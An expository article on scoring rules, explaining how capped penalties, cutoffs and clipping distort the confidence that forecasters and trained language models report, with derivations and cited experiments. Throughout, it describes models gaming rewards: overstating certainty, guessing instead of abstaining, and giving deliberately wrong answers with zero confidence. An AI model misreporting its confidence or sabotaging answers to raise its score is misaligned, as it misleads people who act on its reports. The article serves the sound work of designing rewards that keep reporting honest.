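# How score cutoffs and clipped penalties distort the beliefs that learning agents report

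## Scoring rules and what makes honest reporting pay

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the actual outcome into a score. Weather services, forecasting tournaments and people who train machine-learning models use scoring rules to grade statements like "70% chance of rain", which one day's weather can't prove right or wrong. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an agent gets the best average score it can expect by reporting the probability it believes.

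The guarantee holds for an agent that cares only about its average score. Three common arrangements change the agent's incentives. Under a penalty cap, the evaluator replaces any score worse than a set limit with the limit itself. Under a cutoff, an agent must reach a certain score to keep its place. Under ranking, only the order of the agents' scores counts. Depending on the details, the agent then does best by either hedging or extremising. Hedging means reporting a probability closer to 50%, or to the other forecasters' reports, than the agent's belief is. Extremising means reporting one closer to 0% or 100%.

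In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, wrote that forecasters could end up "playing the system" because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He proposed a score meant to remove that incentive.

### Belief, report and score

An agent's belief, p, is the probability it assigns to an event that either happens or doesn't, such as rain tomorrow. For experiments on people, *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026) makes this concrete by treating someone with a belief of 0.6 as indifferent between a prize if it rains and a known 60% chance of the same prize. The agent's report, q, is the number it gives, which may differ from p.

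A scoring rule fixes two numbers for each report: S(q,1), the score if the event happens, and S(q,0), the score if it doesn't. The agent doesn't know which one it will get, so it weighs them by its belief:

expected score = p × S(q,1) + (1 − p) × S(q,0)

An agent's expected score is the average of the scores its report q would earn under each possible outcome, weighted by the probabilities in its belief p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, an agent can't raise its expected score by misreporting its belief, but some false reports may have the same expected score as the honest one.

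### The best report under the Brier loss and the log score

The Brier loss is the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 or 0. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. (Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his original figures are twice as large.) The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Multiplying out the left side gives p − 2pq + q², and adding and subtracting p² gives the right side. The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty in the event, which no report can change. The other term, (q − p)², is the expected loss that misreporting adds. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier loss is strictly proper.

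The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a report gave to the actual outcome. A report of q scores ln q if the event occurs and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. An agent that believes the event has probability p has an expected score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p. The expected score is therefore highest only when the agent reports its belief.

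For an agent that believes 0.8, the two rules give these expected results:

| Report | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.170 | −0.526 |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.170 | −0.545 |
| 0.99 | 0.196 | −0.929 |
| 1 | 0.200 | minus infinity |

If an agent believes an event is 80% likely, reporting ten percentage points too high raises its expected Brier loss by the same amount as reporting ten points too low. The log score penalizes the overclaim more than the underclaim, and a report of certainty carries a 20% chance of an infinitely bad score, which no number of good scores can offset in an average.

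Expected Brier loss also changes very little near the truth. Reporting one percentage point away from the agent's belief adds only 0.0001 to it, so even a weak outside incentive will move the best report a little. Suppose an agent whose belief is 0.8 also gets a bonus of 0.02 × q, where q is its report, perhaps because a client likes confident forecasts. Its best report is then 0.81, because going any higher would add more to the expected loss than to the bonus.

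Propriety, which concerns forecasters' incentives, is easy to confuse with calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Calibration can be checked in a record of forecasts. In an example from Brier's paper, it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with an average loss of 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The actual forecaster, who distinguished some days from others, had an average loss of about 0.10.

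### Straight lines under a convex curve

The statistician Leonard Savage described the picture behind these derivations in 1971, and it makes the effects of later changes to a score much easier to see. Healy builds it up from bets. A bet that pays $100 if an event happens is worth $60 to a risk-neutral agent who believes the event has a probability of 0.6. Plotted against belief, the bet's value is a straight line rising from $0 to $100, and the value of the opposite bet is a line falling from $100 to $0. If the agent is offered both bets, its choice shows which side of 0.5 its belief lies on.

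Adding a sure payment of $75, which is a flat line, splits the possible beliefs into three groups instead of two. The agent takes the first bet only if its belief is above 0.75, the opposite bet only if its belief is below 0.25, and the $75 in between. Each further option that is best for some range of beliefs divides beliefs more finely, and with one suitable option for every probability, the choice reveals the belief exactly.

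A scoring rule is a menu of this kind, where choosing a report means choosing a bet. Subtracting the Brier loss from 1 gives a score where higher is better. A report of 0.8 then earns 0.36 if the event fails to happen and 0.96 if it happens, so its expected score is a straight line that rises from 0.36 at a belief of 0 to 0.96 at a belief of 1. The upper edge of the lines for all possible reports is the curve G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), a shallow bowl. The line for 0.8 is tangent to this curve at a belief of 0.8, where both have a height of 0.84, and lies below it everywhere else. The gap between the line and the curve at any other belief is the expected score lost by misreporting, which the derivation above showed to be (q − p)².

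This holds in general. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical conditions at 0 and 1, a rule is proper exactly when its lines are tangents to a convex curve, meaning one that never bends downwards. Each direction of the proof is short. The upper edge of any collection of straight lines is convex, and if honesty is always best, the line for each report must touch that edge at its own belief. In the other direction, a tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so no other report can beat the one whose line touches at the agent's belief. You can therefore pick a convex curve G and read a proper rule off it:

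S(q,1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q,0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

where G′ is the slope of the curve.

If the curve has a straight stretch, all the reports along it share one line, and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. The menu with only the two $100 bets is an extreme case. Its curve is a V, and an agent that believes 0.8 does equally well by reporting 0.6. A V can still be useful. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) looked for the rule that gives a forecaster the most reason to gather information when scores are confined to a fixed range. For a single quantity, they found that the best curve is a V with its tip at what the forecaster expected beforehand.

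The picture also shows how a plausible rule can fail to reward honesty. Suppose the score is the probability the agent gave to what happened, which is q if the event occurs and 1 − q if it doesn't. All the lines now cross at a belief of 0.5, and the upper edge consists of only the lines for reports of 0 and 1. An agent that believes the event has a probability of 0.8 expects a score of 0.68 if it reports 0.8 and 0.80 if it reports 1.

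The Brier loss never exceeds 1, yet it is strictly proper, so a scoring rule can be bounded and still reward honesty. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory of forecast evaluation for bounded rules. The Brier loss differs from the log score in how steep its curve is at the ends. The Brier curve has a slope of 1 at a belief of 1. The log score's curve, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), never falls below −0.693, but it becomes vertical at 0 and 1, which is why its penalties can be infinite. The Brier loss is bounded because of the shape of its curve, so every line is still a tangent. Capping the penalties of an existing rule moves the ends of some of its lines, which may then stop being tangents.

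Among rules whose scores stay between 0 and 1, the Brier loss is arguably the best. The more sharply the curve bends, the larger the expected penalty for a small lie. Healy points out that the slope in such a rule can only go from −1 to 1, so the total amount of bending is fixed. The Brier curve spreads this bending evenly, so any other rule's curve must be flatter somewhere.

### Rescaling a score and bending it

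Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change which report is best, because every report's expected score changes in the same way. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006) states a slightly stronger version, in which the added amount may depend on the outcome. For example, giving an agent ten extra points whenever it rains doesn't affect what it should report, because it gets them whatever it reported. The best report is therefore the same whether the agent minimizes Brier's doubled figures, minimizes the loss from 0 to 1, or maximizes 1 minus that loss.

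The multiplier, however, must be the same for both outcomes. If an evaluator doubles the Brier loss only when the event happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 does best by reporting 0.89. This mistake is easy to make. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) discusses an obvious way to share out a fixed prize, which is to divide each forecaster's score by the total of everyone's scores. That total can differ between outcomes, which gives forecasters a reason to shift their reports towards the less likely one.

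Applying a nonlinear function to a score can change the best report even when it keeps every result in the same order, because the expected score also depends on the distances between scores. For example, the square root of the Brier loss is the gap between the report and the outcome, which is 1 minus the score that failed above. Taking the root shrinks large losses relative to small ones, which reduces the relative penalty for confident errors, and the best report for a belief of 0.8 jumps to 1. Squaring the Brier loss instead magnifies large losses relative to small ones, and the best report moves towards 50%, to about 0.61.

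An agent's attitude to risk can also distort its reports. A risk-averse agent will take the sure $75 over a wider range of beliefs than 0.25 to 0.75, so a rule that is proper in dollars can still draw overly cautious reports. Healy describes two remedies that go back to Savage: keep the stakes tiny, or let the score set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Under the second remedy, the agent either wins the prize or doesn't, so there is no range of payoffs for its attitude to risk to distort.

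### Choosing a report and being selected for one

Brier's forecasters could see how the scoring worked and adjust their reports to suit it, but a learning system may arrive at the same report without doing either.

A simple learner might store one number, q, as its reported probability of an event that happens 80% of the time. If it is trained on the Brier loss, each outcome moves q by a small step proportional to the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) minus q. The average step is proportional to 0.8 − q, so q drifts towards 0.8 and stays near it. If the loss is instead the plain gap between q and the outcome, every step is the same size, up when the event happens and down when it doesn't. On average, four steps in five go up, so q climbs to 1. An agent that believed the probability was 0.8 and chose the report with the best expected score would give the same report under each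 rule, but this learner gets there without calculating expected scores.

Selection can also act on whole agents. Population-based training (PBT) trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. These copies include the learners' internal parameters. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) argues that PBT can select directly for parameters that produce a given behaviour. The paper studies learners that change the data they will later meet, but a habit of exaggerating is also encoded in the parameters, so PBT could select for it too.

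The two routes have different requirements. An agent that foresees consequences can adjust to a cutoff as soon as it learns of one, even if its score has never fallen below it. A habit formed by selection can reflect only consequences that occurred during training, and occurred often enough to outweigh luck. But selection requires no understanding or intent, so an agent that doesn't know it is being scored can still end up exaggerating.

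It is also less clear what counts as a trained system's "belief". A calculating agent that says 95% because it scores better still believes 80%. Training may have changed only how the system turns its estimate into a report, or it may have changed the estimate itself, and you can't tell which from the reports alone. A post on the Alignment Forum, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on the motivation behind it. An agent that says 95% because it has worked out that 95% scores better has reason to go back to 80% once that incentive is gone, but one that has only acquired the habit will probably keep saying 95% until further training changes it.

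## What a cap on penalties does to the best report

A penalty cap makes a risky claim cheaper without making it any more likely to be true. The effect is easiest to work out in a quiz where the agent decides only whether to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe a quiz that pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold that the examiner picks. If an agent's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

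p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is above t, so the agent should answer only if it is more than t confident.

At t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9. An agent that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 from answering, so it should abstain. If the examiner caps the penalty at 1, the same agent expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it should answer. The cap lowers the confidence threshold for answering from the intended 90% to 50%.

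With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing the likeliest answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Abstaining scores 0, and at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, which gives it a positive expected score. Most tests of language models work like this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and very little of it.

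The size of the penalty can decide which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. With no penalty for errors, o4-mini scores higher, but any penalty above about 0.08 per error puts GPT-5-mini ahead. When researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, it almost stopped abstaining, and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong.

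Language models respond to the scoring when told about it, but often not enough. In tests that Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026, four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. All four scored above 0 at a penalty of 1, so an examiner who tested no higher penalty could have missed the overconfidence.

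### A probability report as a stack of quizzes

The same reasoning covers probability reports, because you can break a report into many small quizzes, one for every threshold between 0 and 1, all about whether the same event will happen. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse reward rules built this way in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Reporting q means answering every quiz with a threshold below q and abstaining from the rest. Only quizzes with thresholds below the agent's belief p are worth answering, so the agent does best by reporting p.

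The examiner can also give each quiz its own stakes. If the stakes are 2(1 − t), a right answer to the quiz at threshold t earns 2(1 − t) and a wrong one loses 2t. Integrating these from 0 to q gives the total reward for a report of q, which is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and −q² if it doesn't. This is the negative of the Brier loss, plus one point whenever the event happens. The extra point doesn't change the best report.

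The stack gives a test for any smooth rule. When an agent raises its report slightly from q, it gains if the event happens and loses if it doesn't. Honesty is best only if the gain and the loss are in the ratio 1 − q to q. At a report of 0.9, the ratio is 1 to 9, as in the quiz with t = 0.9. A penalty cap removes the loss for every report it applies to but leaves the gain.

### Capping the Brier loss

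Suppose an evaluator caps the Brier loss at 0.81. Since 0.9² = 0.81, the cap lowers the loss only for reports above 0.9 when the event does not happen and reports below 0.1 when it does. In the stack of quizzes, the running total of penalties reaches 0.81 at a threshold of 0.9. Wrong answers beyond that threshold add no further penalty, so an agent that would go as high as 0.9 should report 1 instead.

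An agent with a belief of 0.85 does best to report 1, even though the cap would not affect its score if it reported honestly. To report 1, it has to take the quizzes between 0.85 and 0.9, which are bad bets for it and have a total expected loss of 0.05² = 0.0025. But it also gets the free quizzes between 0.9 and 1, and their total expected gain of 0.85 × 0.1² = 0.0085 is larger than that loss.

If a cap of c doesn't affect the penalties for an honest report of p, reporting 1 has a lower expected loss than honesty exactly when p > c. A report of 1 loses nothing if the event happens and c if it doesn't, so its expected loss is (1 − p)c. The honest report's expected loss is p(1 − p), and dividing both by 1 − p leaves c and p to compare. If the belief is so high that the cap limits the honest report's penalty too, moving to 1 is still better because it reduces the loss when the event happens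 and adds nothing when it doesn't.

When the cap c is at least 0.5, agents with beliefs above c do best to report 1, and by symmetry those with beliefs below 1 − c do best to report 0. Agents in between do best to report their true beliefs. At c = 0.81, the cap can reduce the penalty for reports above 0.9, but it makes 1 the best report for every agent with a belief above 0.81.

As the cap falls to 0.5, the honest range shrinks to a single point at 50%. A cap of 0.5 reduces penalties only for reports above about 71% or below about 29%, but it makes 0% or 100% the best report for every belief except 50%. For example, an agent that believes 60% has an expected loss of 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.20 if it reports 100%. With a cap below 0.5, even an agent that believes 50% does better by reporting 0% or 100%.

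An agent that compares all possible reports will find the best one, but a learner that adjusts its report in small steps may not. For a belief of 0.85 and a cap of 0.81, the expected loss is 0.1275 at the honest report of 0.85, rises to 0.1300 at 0.9, and then falls to 0.1215 at 1. A learner that follows the slope of the capped loss could settle at 0.85 because small moves in either direction increase the expected loss.

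The learner might not stay there, though. Above 0.9, the capped loss is flat when the event doesn't happen, so failures no longer lower the report, but successes still raise it. If a run of successes takes the report past 0.9, it won't come back down. For events that happen more than 90% of the time, there is no hump to cross, so the learner's steps on average raise the report past 0.9 and towards 1.

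Some experimental evidence suggests that lighter penalties for overclaiming make trained models more overconfident. Tan and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions and state their confidence, using reward rules that all made honesty a best policy but differed in whether they penalized overclaiming or underclaiming more. Models trained under the rules that penalized overclaiming less were generally more overconfident. The exception was one model on one set of mathematics problems, which the researchers attributed to badly formatted answers. None of these rules capped the penalty. A cap should also increase overconfidence, and it changes the best report itself, so I expect its effect to be at least as visible where beliefs are high.

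### Capping the log score

Evaluators have good reasons to limit the log score, since the penalty for one confident mistake can be unlimited. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that AI agents can state confidences very close to 0 or 1, where the log score punishes failure sharply. Harsh penalties can also stop a model from trying. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, the reward was 1 for a correct answer plus the log score of the stated confidence. If the model had less than about a 65% chance of getting a question right, trying to answer it had a lower expected reward than giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0. On the easier problems in a mathematics set, a model trained this way got almost nothing right, while one rewarded only for correctness got 53% right.

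Suppose the evaluator caps the penalty at the one for giving 1% to what happened, which is ln 0.01, or about −4.61. Reports above 99% can't score worse than this if the event fails to happen, so the best of them is 100%, which scores 0 if the event happens. Write d for the chance of being wrong, 1 − p, and ε for the capped probability, here 0.01. Claiming certainty has an expected score of d ln ε, and it beats an honest report when

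d ln ε > (1 − d) ln(1 − d) + d ln d

Moving d ln d to the left and dividing by −d gives

ln(d/ε) < −((1 − d)/d) ln(1 − d)

When d is small, ln(1 − d) is close to −d, so the right side is close to 1. Reporting certainty therefore gives the higher expected score when ln(d/ε) is below about 1. This happens when the chance of being wrong, d, is less than about e (roughly 2.7) times the capped probability, ε.

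For a cap at 1%, the approximation puts the boundary at a 2.72% chance of being wrong, and the exact figure is 2.68%. Every agent with a belief above about 97.3% does best to report 100%. At a belief of 98%, for instance, honesty has an expected score of −0.0980 and certainty has one of −0.0921. The approximation gets worse as the cap gets tighter:

| Capped probability | Cap touches reports above | Report 100% if belief is above | Boundary from the approximation |
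|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.73% | 99.73% |
| 1% | 99% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 5% | 95% | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 76.1% | 72.8% |

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a recent system for training language models to forecast events. Its optional log-score reward caps the penalty by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. They prove by counterexample that this reward isn't proper, since an agent whose chance of being wrong is below 0.001 does better by claiming certainty. The derivation above shows that the same is true for any chance below about 0.0027.

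The incentive is weak in this case. An agent can gain slightly less than ε at most by claiming certainty, which here is under 0.001 per forecast, and training noise could easily hide a gain that small. Ye and colleagues also used the Brier score, which needs no such floor, for their main experiments. With ε at 10%, an agent could gain nearly a hundred times more by claiming certainty.

### Why the damage starts before the cap

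In both examples, the cap makes a dishonest report score best on average for some beliefs whose honest reports it never clips. The same happens with any strictly proper rule, as we can see by drawing each report's expected score as a straight line under a convex curve, touching the curve only at the matching belief.

Let a be the high report whose worst score equals the cap. The lines for reports above a start below the cap at a belief of 0. The evaluator raises their left ends to the cap, where the line for a also starts, and leaves their right ends unchanged. Higher reports score better when the event happens, so the line for a report of 1 has the highest right end. Since all these lines now start at the same point, the line for 1 lies above the others at every belief greater than 0.

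At a belief of a, the line for a touches the curve, so the line for 1 must be above the curve there. Because the line for 1 and the curve are both continuous, the line is also above the curve for some beliefs below a. Agents with those beliefs do better by reporting 1 than by being honest. For the Brier loss capped at c, if we subtract losses from 1, the line for 1 has height 1 − c(1 − p). It crosses the curve 1 − p(1 − p) at p = c, as before.

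A looser cap moves the point where an extreme report starts to score better than an honest one closer to certainty, but can't remove it while the cap still reduces the penalty for some reports. Honest reporting is always best only if the cap is at least as high as the largest penalty the rule can give. For the Brier loss, that means a cap of at least 1, which never changes a score.

### Ceilings on rewards

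A ceiling on rewards, which limits how good a score can get, has a much milder effect than a cap on penalties. Suppose the evaluator counts any Brier loss below 0.01 as 0.01. Since (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, this changes the scores of reports above 0.9 when the event happens and reports below 0.1 when it doesn't. The penalty cap at 0.81 changes the scores of the same reports when they turn out wrong.

If an agent with a belief of 0.95 raises its report from 0.9 to 0.95, it now gains nothing if the event happens, and its loss increases from 0.81 to about 0.90 if the event doesn't. It does best to report 0.9, and so does every agent with a belief between 0.9 and 1. An agent certain that the event will happen expects the same loss from any report of 0.9 or higher.

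In the picture, a ceiling lowers the right ends of some lines. Lowering a line can't lift it above the curve, so an agent whose honest report the ceiling doesn't touch still has no better option. The best reports under the two limits are:

| Belief | Best report with losses capped at 0.81 | Best report with losses below 0.01 counted as 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
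| 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 |

The errors also differ in how much they can mislead someone who acts on the report. Under the ceiling, a report of 90% means the agent's belief is at least 90%, so the reader underestimates the probability by at most ten points. Under the cap, an agent that believes 82% can report 100%, and a reader who takes that report at face value will be wrong almost one time in five.

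Using both limits removes the incentive to exaggerate, because every report above 0.9 then scores the same as 0.9. This is equivalent to report clipping, which moves reports into a range before scoring them.

### Limited liability

An agent that can't lose more points than it has faces a capped penalty even when the scoring rule has no cap, so it has reason to take larger risks as its score falls. In the quiz with t = 0.9, a wrong answer should lose 9 points, but an agent with only 3 points can lose only 3, so it gains on average by answering whenever its confidence is above 75%. With 1 point, that threshold drops to 50%, and with none, the agent can guess at everything.

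In economics, limited liability means that a contract can never require the agent to pay the employer. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, explain that without this constraint an employer can often pay nothing on average and pass all the risk to the agent. With it, someone else bears any loss the agent would have had to cover, so a bet that is bad overall can be good for the agent.

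Limited liability is compatible with honest reporting if the designer accounts for it from the start. Papireddygari and Waggoner treat a menu of contracts as a proper scoring rule, so under limited liability the designer needs a convex curve whose tangents never fall below zero at either end. Paying an agent 1 minus its Brier loss meets this condition. The incentive to gamble arises when a contract relies on penalties that the agent can't pay.

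## Limiting penalties without rewarding false certainty

People who train models limit the log score because one bad example can otherwise outweigh many good ones. Suppose a model gives 99.9999% to the right answer, but someone has mislabelled the question. Under the log score, the model's loss is 13.8, about the same as its total loss on twenty questions where it reports 50%. A more confident report would have led to an even larger loss. Under the Brier loss, the mislabelled question can never add more than four of those 50% questions would.

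For this reason, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, add the Brier loss to the log loss when they train small models to sort legal documents. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, use the same sum for a model that chooses among listed options. The sum still has no limit, so the Brier term can only dilute the effect of a wrong label. *ConfClip* (2025) reports that training can become unstable when a language model's rewards depend directly on its confidence, so it adds a clipping step.

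Another approach is to limit the range of the reports. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, to forecast news events. They moved every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it, so the worst possible log score was about −6.9. They could then give replies with no readable forecast a fixed score of −8, lower than any forecast could get.

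### Clipping the report instead of the score

A penalty cap and report clipping can set the same worst score and still give an agent different incentives. With the limit at 1%, a report of 100% scores ln 0.01 under either one if the event doesn't happen. If the event does happen, the report scores 0 under the cap but ln 0.99, or about −0.01, under report clipping, because the evaluator treats 100% as 99%. That hundredth of a point is enough to remove the incentive to claim certainty. For an agent that believes 98%, the expected log scores are:

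| Report | No limit | Penalty cap at 1% | Reports clipped to 1–99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.0980 | −0.0980 | −0.0980 |
| 99% | −0.1020 | −0.1020 | −0.1020 |
| 100% | minus infinity | −0.0921 | −0.1020 |

In the picture of straight lines under a curve, the cap raises one end of some lines, which creates bets that are too generous. Clipping only removes lines, so an agent with a belief of 98% can still choose the line for 98%. That line was the best of the full set, so it is also the best of those that remain. The same is true for every belief between 1% and 99%.

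The clipped rule scores every report from 99% to 100% as if it were 99%. An agent that believes 99.8% gets its best available expected score from any report in this range, because the expected log score rises as the report approaches the belief. The agent therefore loses nothing by reporting 99.8%, but it would do equally well with any other report in the range. This makes the rule proper but not strictly proper.

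If reports are clipped at 99%, an agent that believes 99.2% gets the same expected score by reporting 100%, and a very small outside reward for sounding confident would make it do so. An evaluator can avoid misleading readers by publishing such a forecast as "99% or more". The loss of detail matters most for rare events. If reports are clipped at 0.1%, an agent has no incentive to work out whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

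A learner can also get stuck in the flat range. Suppose it reports 99.5% for events that happen 90% of the time, and adjusts its report by following the slope of the score. Between 99% and 100%, the slope is zero whether or not the event happens, so the learner stays at 99.5%. A learner that tries varied reports can escape, because those just below 99% score better on average.

### Questions with more than two answers

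The idea of limiting the log score this way goes back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, they looked for strictly proper rules to grade tests in which students assign probabilities to the possible answers. Tan and colleagues compare clipping a language model's confidence to the "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in that paper.

Limits are harder to add when a question has three or more possible answers. Shuford and colleagues proved that the log score is then the only proper rule that depends smoothly on just the probability given to the true answer. McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic scoring*, proved this without assuming smoothness. You therefore can't change the shape of the log score, still using only that probability, and keep honesty the best policy. With two answers, the restriction excludes nothing, because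 the probability of one answer fixes the probability of the other.

Suppose an agent's beliefs about three answers are 60%, 39.5% and 0.5%, and the evaluator counts any probability below 1% as 1%. The third answer then scores the same whether the agent reports 0.5% or 0%, so the agent can raise its expected score by about 0.005 by reporting 60.3%, 39.7% and 0%. Ye and colleagues' optional log reward has the same weakness on events with several outcomes, but its floor is 0.1%, so the possible gain is much smaller.

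The evaluator can fix this by adjusting the whole forecast at once. It decides which forecasts to allow, such as those that give every answer at least 1%, and scores the allowed forecast with the best expected score under the agent's reported probabilities. In the example, this is 59.7%, 39.3% and 1%. The agent can't raise its expected score by misreporting its beliefs, because the evaluator already picks the best allowed forecast for the beliefs it reports. With two answers, the procedure is the same as ordinary report clipping.

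### Training only the confidence

A clipped log score can train a language model to state its confidence much more accurately. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, answer trivia questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. They divided the rating by 10 to get a probability and rewarded the model with the log score, using a clipping value of 0.001. The model wrote its answer first, and the training treated that answer as fixed and rewarded only the confidence.

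Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers sorted by stated confidence. On TriviaQA, the dataset used for training, it fell from 0.346 to 0.023. Before training, the model rated most of its answers 8 or higher. Afterward, it used much more of the scale, and the chance that a right answer was rated higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%, as you would expect when the training doesn't reward the answers themselves.

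The improvement only partly carried over to other questions. Without further training, the calibration error on a set of medical exam questions fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but on a set of common-sense questions it rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293. The method also worked less well on some other models. For Qwen-2.5-3B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.533 to 0.148. These results do not separate the effect of the clipping from the effect of the log score.

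Bani-Harouni and colleagues write that they clip confidence, q, to between 0.001 and 0.999, but their printed formula clips it only at the bottom. The formula gives a right answer ln(max(q, 0.001)) and a wrong answer ln(min(1 − q, 0.999)). A wrong answer with a confidence of 10 (q = 1) would therefore still score ln 0, the infinite penalty that the clipping is meant to prevent.

The printed formula is probably a mistake, because the paper also scales the reward to lie between −1 and 1, which requires a finite worst score. Clipping at both ends would make the worst score finite, but so would capping the penalty, which would make the rule improper. On an eleven-point scale, the two versions hardly differ. An agent choosing between ratings of 9 and 10 does best to report 10 if its belief is above about 97.8%, and this threshold differs by only about 0.02 percentage points between them.

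### When the agent also chooses the answer

If training rewards the answer and the confidence together, an agent can improve its score by making its own success easier to predict. The simplest way is to give an answer that it knows is wrong and state a confidence of zero. This is a perfect forecast under both the log score and the Brier loss, so its penalty is 0. An honest attempt has some expected penalty unless the agent is certain. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on either of these rules alone, it got fewer than one question in a thousand right on every set they tried.

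The obvious remedy is to pay the agent for being right as well. Log-1, as Tan and colleagues call the reward of one point for a right answer plus the log score, does this, but it still makes deliberately wrong answers pay when the agent's chance of being right is below about 65%. That threshold comes from the expected reward for honesty. An agent whose best answer has probability p of being right expects, if it reports p honestly,

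p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

When p is below about 0.648, this is less than 0, which is what a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns.

A bigger bonus for being right lowers this break-even point but can't remove it. If an agent honestly reports a small chance p of being right and its answer turns out to be right, the log score penalizes it heavily. A deliberately wrong answer avoids that risk. For small p, the expected penalty for an honest attempt is about p × (1 + ln(1/p)), while a bonus of B adds B × p on average. Since ln(1/p) grows without limit as p shrinks, the penalty exceeds the bonus whenever p is below about e^(1 − B). Even with a bonus of 5, the agent does better by deliberately answering wrong when its chance of being right is below about 1.8%.

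Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid the problem by using the Brier loss instead. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence. An honest agent expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This expected reward is never negative and always rises with p, so the agent does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence. Damani and colleagues show that other bounded proper scoring rules also work if the bonus for a right answer is large enough.

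They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B with a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. A model rewarded only for correctness got 63.0% right, with a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term cut the calibration error to 0.03, with 62.1% right. On six sets of questions that neither model had trained on, the calibration error was 0.46 without the Brier term and 0.21 with it, and the model trained with the term was also slightly more accurate.

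Shuford and colleagues had already considered students who must supply their own answers. They found that an honest scoring system also worked in this case after a small modification, which Tan and colleagues describe as a constant reward for including the right answer.

### The condition for an honest best effort

The weight on the Brier loss matters as well as its shape. If the reward subtracts twice the Brier loss, which Tan and colleagues call Brier-2, an honest agent expects p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative below p = 0.5, so the agent does better by giving up on any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly.

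Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. They require three things:

- Stating a higher confidence must increase the reward for a right answer and reduce it for a wrong one.
- The honest confidence must have the best expected reward.
- An honest agent's expected reward must rise with its chance of being right.

If the first two conditions hold, you only need to check the third at a confidence of zero, where a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. At any confidence, the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one equals the rate at which an honest agent's expected reward changes as its chance of being right grows. The first condition ensures that this difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so if it isn't negative at zero, it isn't negative at any higher confidence.

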